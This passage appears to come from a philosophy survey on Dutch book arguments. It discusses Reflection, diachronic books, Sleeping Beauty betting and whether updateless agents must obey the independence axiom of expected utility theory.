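Other critics argue that some books never guaranteed a loss. They mainly target Bas van Fraassen's 1984 argument for a principle called *Reflection*. It requires your current probability for a claim, supposing that you will later give it probability r, to be r. Most philosophers reject the principle because you may expect to be drunk, forgetful or brainwashed later.

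Mahtani, in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, imagines a woman called Delia who thinks it 70 percent likely that kebabs are healthy. She gives a 20 percent chance to being drunk by 10 pm and 90 percent sure of it, but she wouldn't trust that opinion. A bookie offers her three trades:

1. She pays 4p for a ticket that returns 20p if she is 90 percent sure at 10 pm.
2. She sells him, for 70p, a ticket that pays £1 if kebabs are healthy. The sale lapses if she isn't 90 percent sure at 10 pm.
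3. If she is 90 percent sure at 10 pm, she buys the second ticket back for 90p.

An agent who distrusts her drunken opinions loses 4p whatever happens, although her distrust seems reasonable. If this Dutch book is sound, it may discredit the method used to support conditionalization, because the Dutch book for conditionalization has the same structure.

Rescorla replies in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* that Delia's loss looks certain only because we consider too few ways the betting could go. The bookie can guarantee her loss only if he knows her state of mind at 10 pm. Suppose she is 90 percent sure that kebabs are healthy, but he misjudges her and makes no third offer. If kebabs are unhealthy, she gains 16p on the first ticket and keeps the 70p from the second, so she finishes 86p ahead. Asking her what she believes may not help, because people are sometimes wrong about their own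 beliefs. In one of Rescorla's examples, a defence attorney who is nearly sure that his client is guilty convinces himself that he is less sure. Once we allow for such errors, a person who violates Reflection but conditionalizes escapes the sure loss, unlike one who violates conditionalization.

This reply doesn't help the evidential thirder. Briggs's bookie makes the same offer at every awakening, so he doesn't have to detect what Beauty believes when she wakes.

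Mahtani rejects Delia's book for a different reason. She compares incoherent degrees of belief to logically inconsistent claims, which can't all be true however we interpret their non-logical words. By analogy, a set of bets shows incoherence only if it loses under every such interpretation. Someone who is 60 percent sure that all whales are mammals and 50 percent sure that not all of them are can buy tickets on both claims for a total of £1.10 and collect only £1, whatever "whales" means.

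Delia's bets don't pass this test. Suppose the word "credence" meant half a person's degree of belief, so that a degree of belief of 0.9 counted as a credence of 0.45. Delia would then lose 4p on the first ticket, and the sale of the second would not go through. But the bookie, who acts on Delia's real state of mind at 10 pm, would still sell her a ticket on kebabs for 90p. If kebabs are healthy, Delia ends 6p ahead. Mahtani leaves open whether the Dutch book for conditionalization passes the test.

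Rescorla objects that people bet on what a sentence means, not on the words themselves. The Sleeping Beauty problem gives this objection some support. The word "heads" in the bets could refer to something unrelated to the coin, while the coin still determines how often Beauty wakes. Without the bonuses, Briggs's bets would then lose between $5 and $25 in all four combinations, but Hitchcock's would gain $5 in two of them. Under the test, Briggs's book would therefore count against evidential thirders, but Hitchcock's would not count against causal halfers, even though both agents misjudge the same repeated bet.

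### The inconsistency behind the bets

Foresight, refusal and bans all concern whether the agent would lose money, but many defenders of Dutch books reply that their argument doesn't depend on the loss. Following Ramsey and Skyrms, Armendt treats the bookie as a dramatic device that illustrates a flaw the agent has even if nobody bets. The flaw is that she values the same thing in two ways at the same time. The person with the rain tickets values a guaranteed dollar at $1 when it is offered as a plain dollar and at $1.20 when it is offered as a pair of tickets. A bookie could exploit this by selling it to her at the higher price and buying it back at the lower one.

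Christensen agrees that the book reveals an inconsistency but thinks Skyrms's account puts it in the wrong place, among the agent's preferences. A being with beliefs and no preferences at all would still be making a mistake if it were more confident of P than of "P or Q". He proposes a version of the argument that doesn't treat beliefs as dispositions to bet:

1. A degree of belief *sanctions* certain odds as fair. If you are two-thirds sure of something, then, other things being equal, you should regard a bet on it at 2 to 1 as fair, even if you would never place one.
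2. If someone could work out in advance how to exploit a set of odds for a sure gain, those odds are defective.
3. If a single set of beliefs sanctions defective odds, the beliefs are defective.

He doesn't regard this as a knock-down proof. Its advantage is that it survives every defence based on seeing, declining or forbidding the bets.

The argument has less force against the agents in this dispute. An evidential thirder's beliefs make 2 to 1 the fair odds on tails, but she takes Briggs's bet at 4 to 1 because of how EDT counts her winnings. The Dutch book therefore doesn't show that the 2 to 1 odds are defective. The inconsistency must lie in the combination of her beliefs and her decision theory.

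She also makes her conflicting valuations of the awakening bets at different times, one on Sunday and the other when she wakes. Armendt distinguishes such a change of mind from the conflict within a divided mind. Everyone who learns something changes some valuations, so a critic needs a further reason to call this change a flaw.

### Two people with one bank account

Christensen (1991), in *Clever bookies and coherent beliefs*, had already questioned whether books spread over time reveal any such flaw. Miller (2022), in *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures*, recounts Christensen's comparison with a husband and wife who disagree about the weather and share a bank account. Suppose she thinks rain is 70 percent likely and he thinks it is 40 percent likely. A bookie sells her a $1 ticket on rain for 70 cents and buys the same ticket from him for 40 cents. The account loses 30 cents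 whether or not it rains, but neither spouse need be irrational, since they may have started with different reasonable opinions.

If we replace the husband with the wife as she will be tomorrow, we get a diachronic Dutch book. Christensen concludes that such books don't by themselves show irrationality. Ordinary forgetting supports the same conclusion, in an example Miller takes from W. J. Talbott. You know what you had for breakfast today and expect to be less sure of it in a year. A bookie could exploit the difference, yet you have done nothing obviously wrong. The conclusion is a problem for Christensen because he accepts conditionalization, and diachronic Dutch books are its leading support.

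Miller denies that we can excuse the couple and the forgetful person while condemning someone whose beliefs conflict at a single time. He attributes all three cases to what computer scientists call a *Byzantine failure*, in which part of a system produces an arbitrary wrong value and nothing in the system corrects it. This happens when two friends add up a restaurant bill and get different totals, and nobody else can check the sum. In his view, an agent free of such failures could meet a very strong standard of rationality, but that standard doesn't apply to human beings.

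His explanation fits arithmetic slips better than it fits Sleeping Beauty. An evidential thirder changes her probability of heads because of what she takes to be new evidence, and the agent who learns how Omega's coin landed hasn't made an error either. Each agent's earlier and later selves are more like a couple in which only one partner has seen the weather forecast. The couple could protect their account by agreeing on a joint policy before the forecast, which is how an updateless agent would handle the bets. The Dutch book was supposed to settle whether a single person must treat her later self as a partner in such a policy.

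### Updateless agents and the case for expected utility

The usual betting arguments also pose a problem for updateless agents. Participants in online discussions of updateless choice have argued that the standard case for maximizing expected utility assumes updating, so an updateless agent can't take for granted that it should maximize expected utility.

The charge concerns the *independence* axiom, which says that if you prefer one prospect to another, you should still prefer it when a chance event might replace both with the same third prospect. Suppose a woman prefers $1 million for certain to a 90 percent chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45 percent chance of $5 million to a 50 percent chance of $1 million. She violates independence, because the second pair offers the same prospects as the first if a coin lands heads, and nothing if it lands tails.

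A bookie can exploit her with two trades. She starts with a ticket for $1 million if a fair coin lands heads. Before the toss, she pays a penny to swap it for a ticket that gives her a 90 percent chance of $5 million on heads. If the coin lands heads, she pays another penny to swap back. She ends up two pennies worse off on heads, and one penny worse off on tails, than if she had kept her first ticket.

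She pays the second penny only because she updates. Once she has seen heads, she ignores the tails branch and compares a certain $1 million with a 90 percent chance of $5 million. An updateless agent with the same preferences picks a policy before the toss. This agent most prefers the 45 percent chance of $5 million, so she pays one penny for it and keeps her ticket on heads. She violates independence, but the bookie can't exploit her. This also answers a participant's suggestion that an agent must accept independence to stay consistent over time.

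Another comment claims that paying in counterfactual mugging itself violates independence, because refusing is better than paying when only tails is considered, but paying is better once the prize on heads is included. This example is less clear because the prize depends on the payment, so the third prospect isn't the same in both mixtures.

A critic can assume that an updateful agent judges each trade by her current probabilities, because that is how she chooses. An updateless agent doesn't choose that way, so she needs some other reason to rank policies by their ex ante value. She could instead rank the prospects her policies produce in a way that violates independence. One participant considers both positions incomplete, because the case for expected utility takes updating for granted and updatelessness lacks an account of how an agent's choices should fit together.

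The charge affects some comparisons more than others. The $4,950 advantage of paying in counterfactual mugging is an average over heads and tails, so it supports paying only if the agent has reason to maximize that average. In the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma, always paying leaves her $9,900 richer than never paying however the coin lands, so she can prefer it without averaging.
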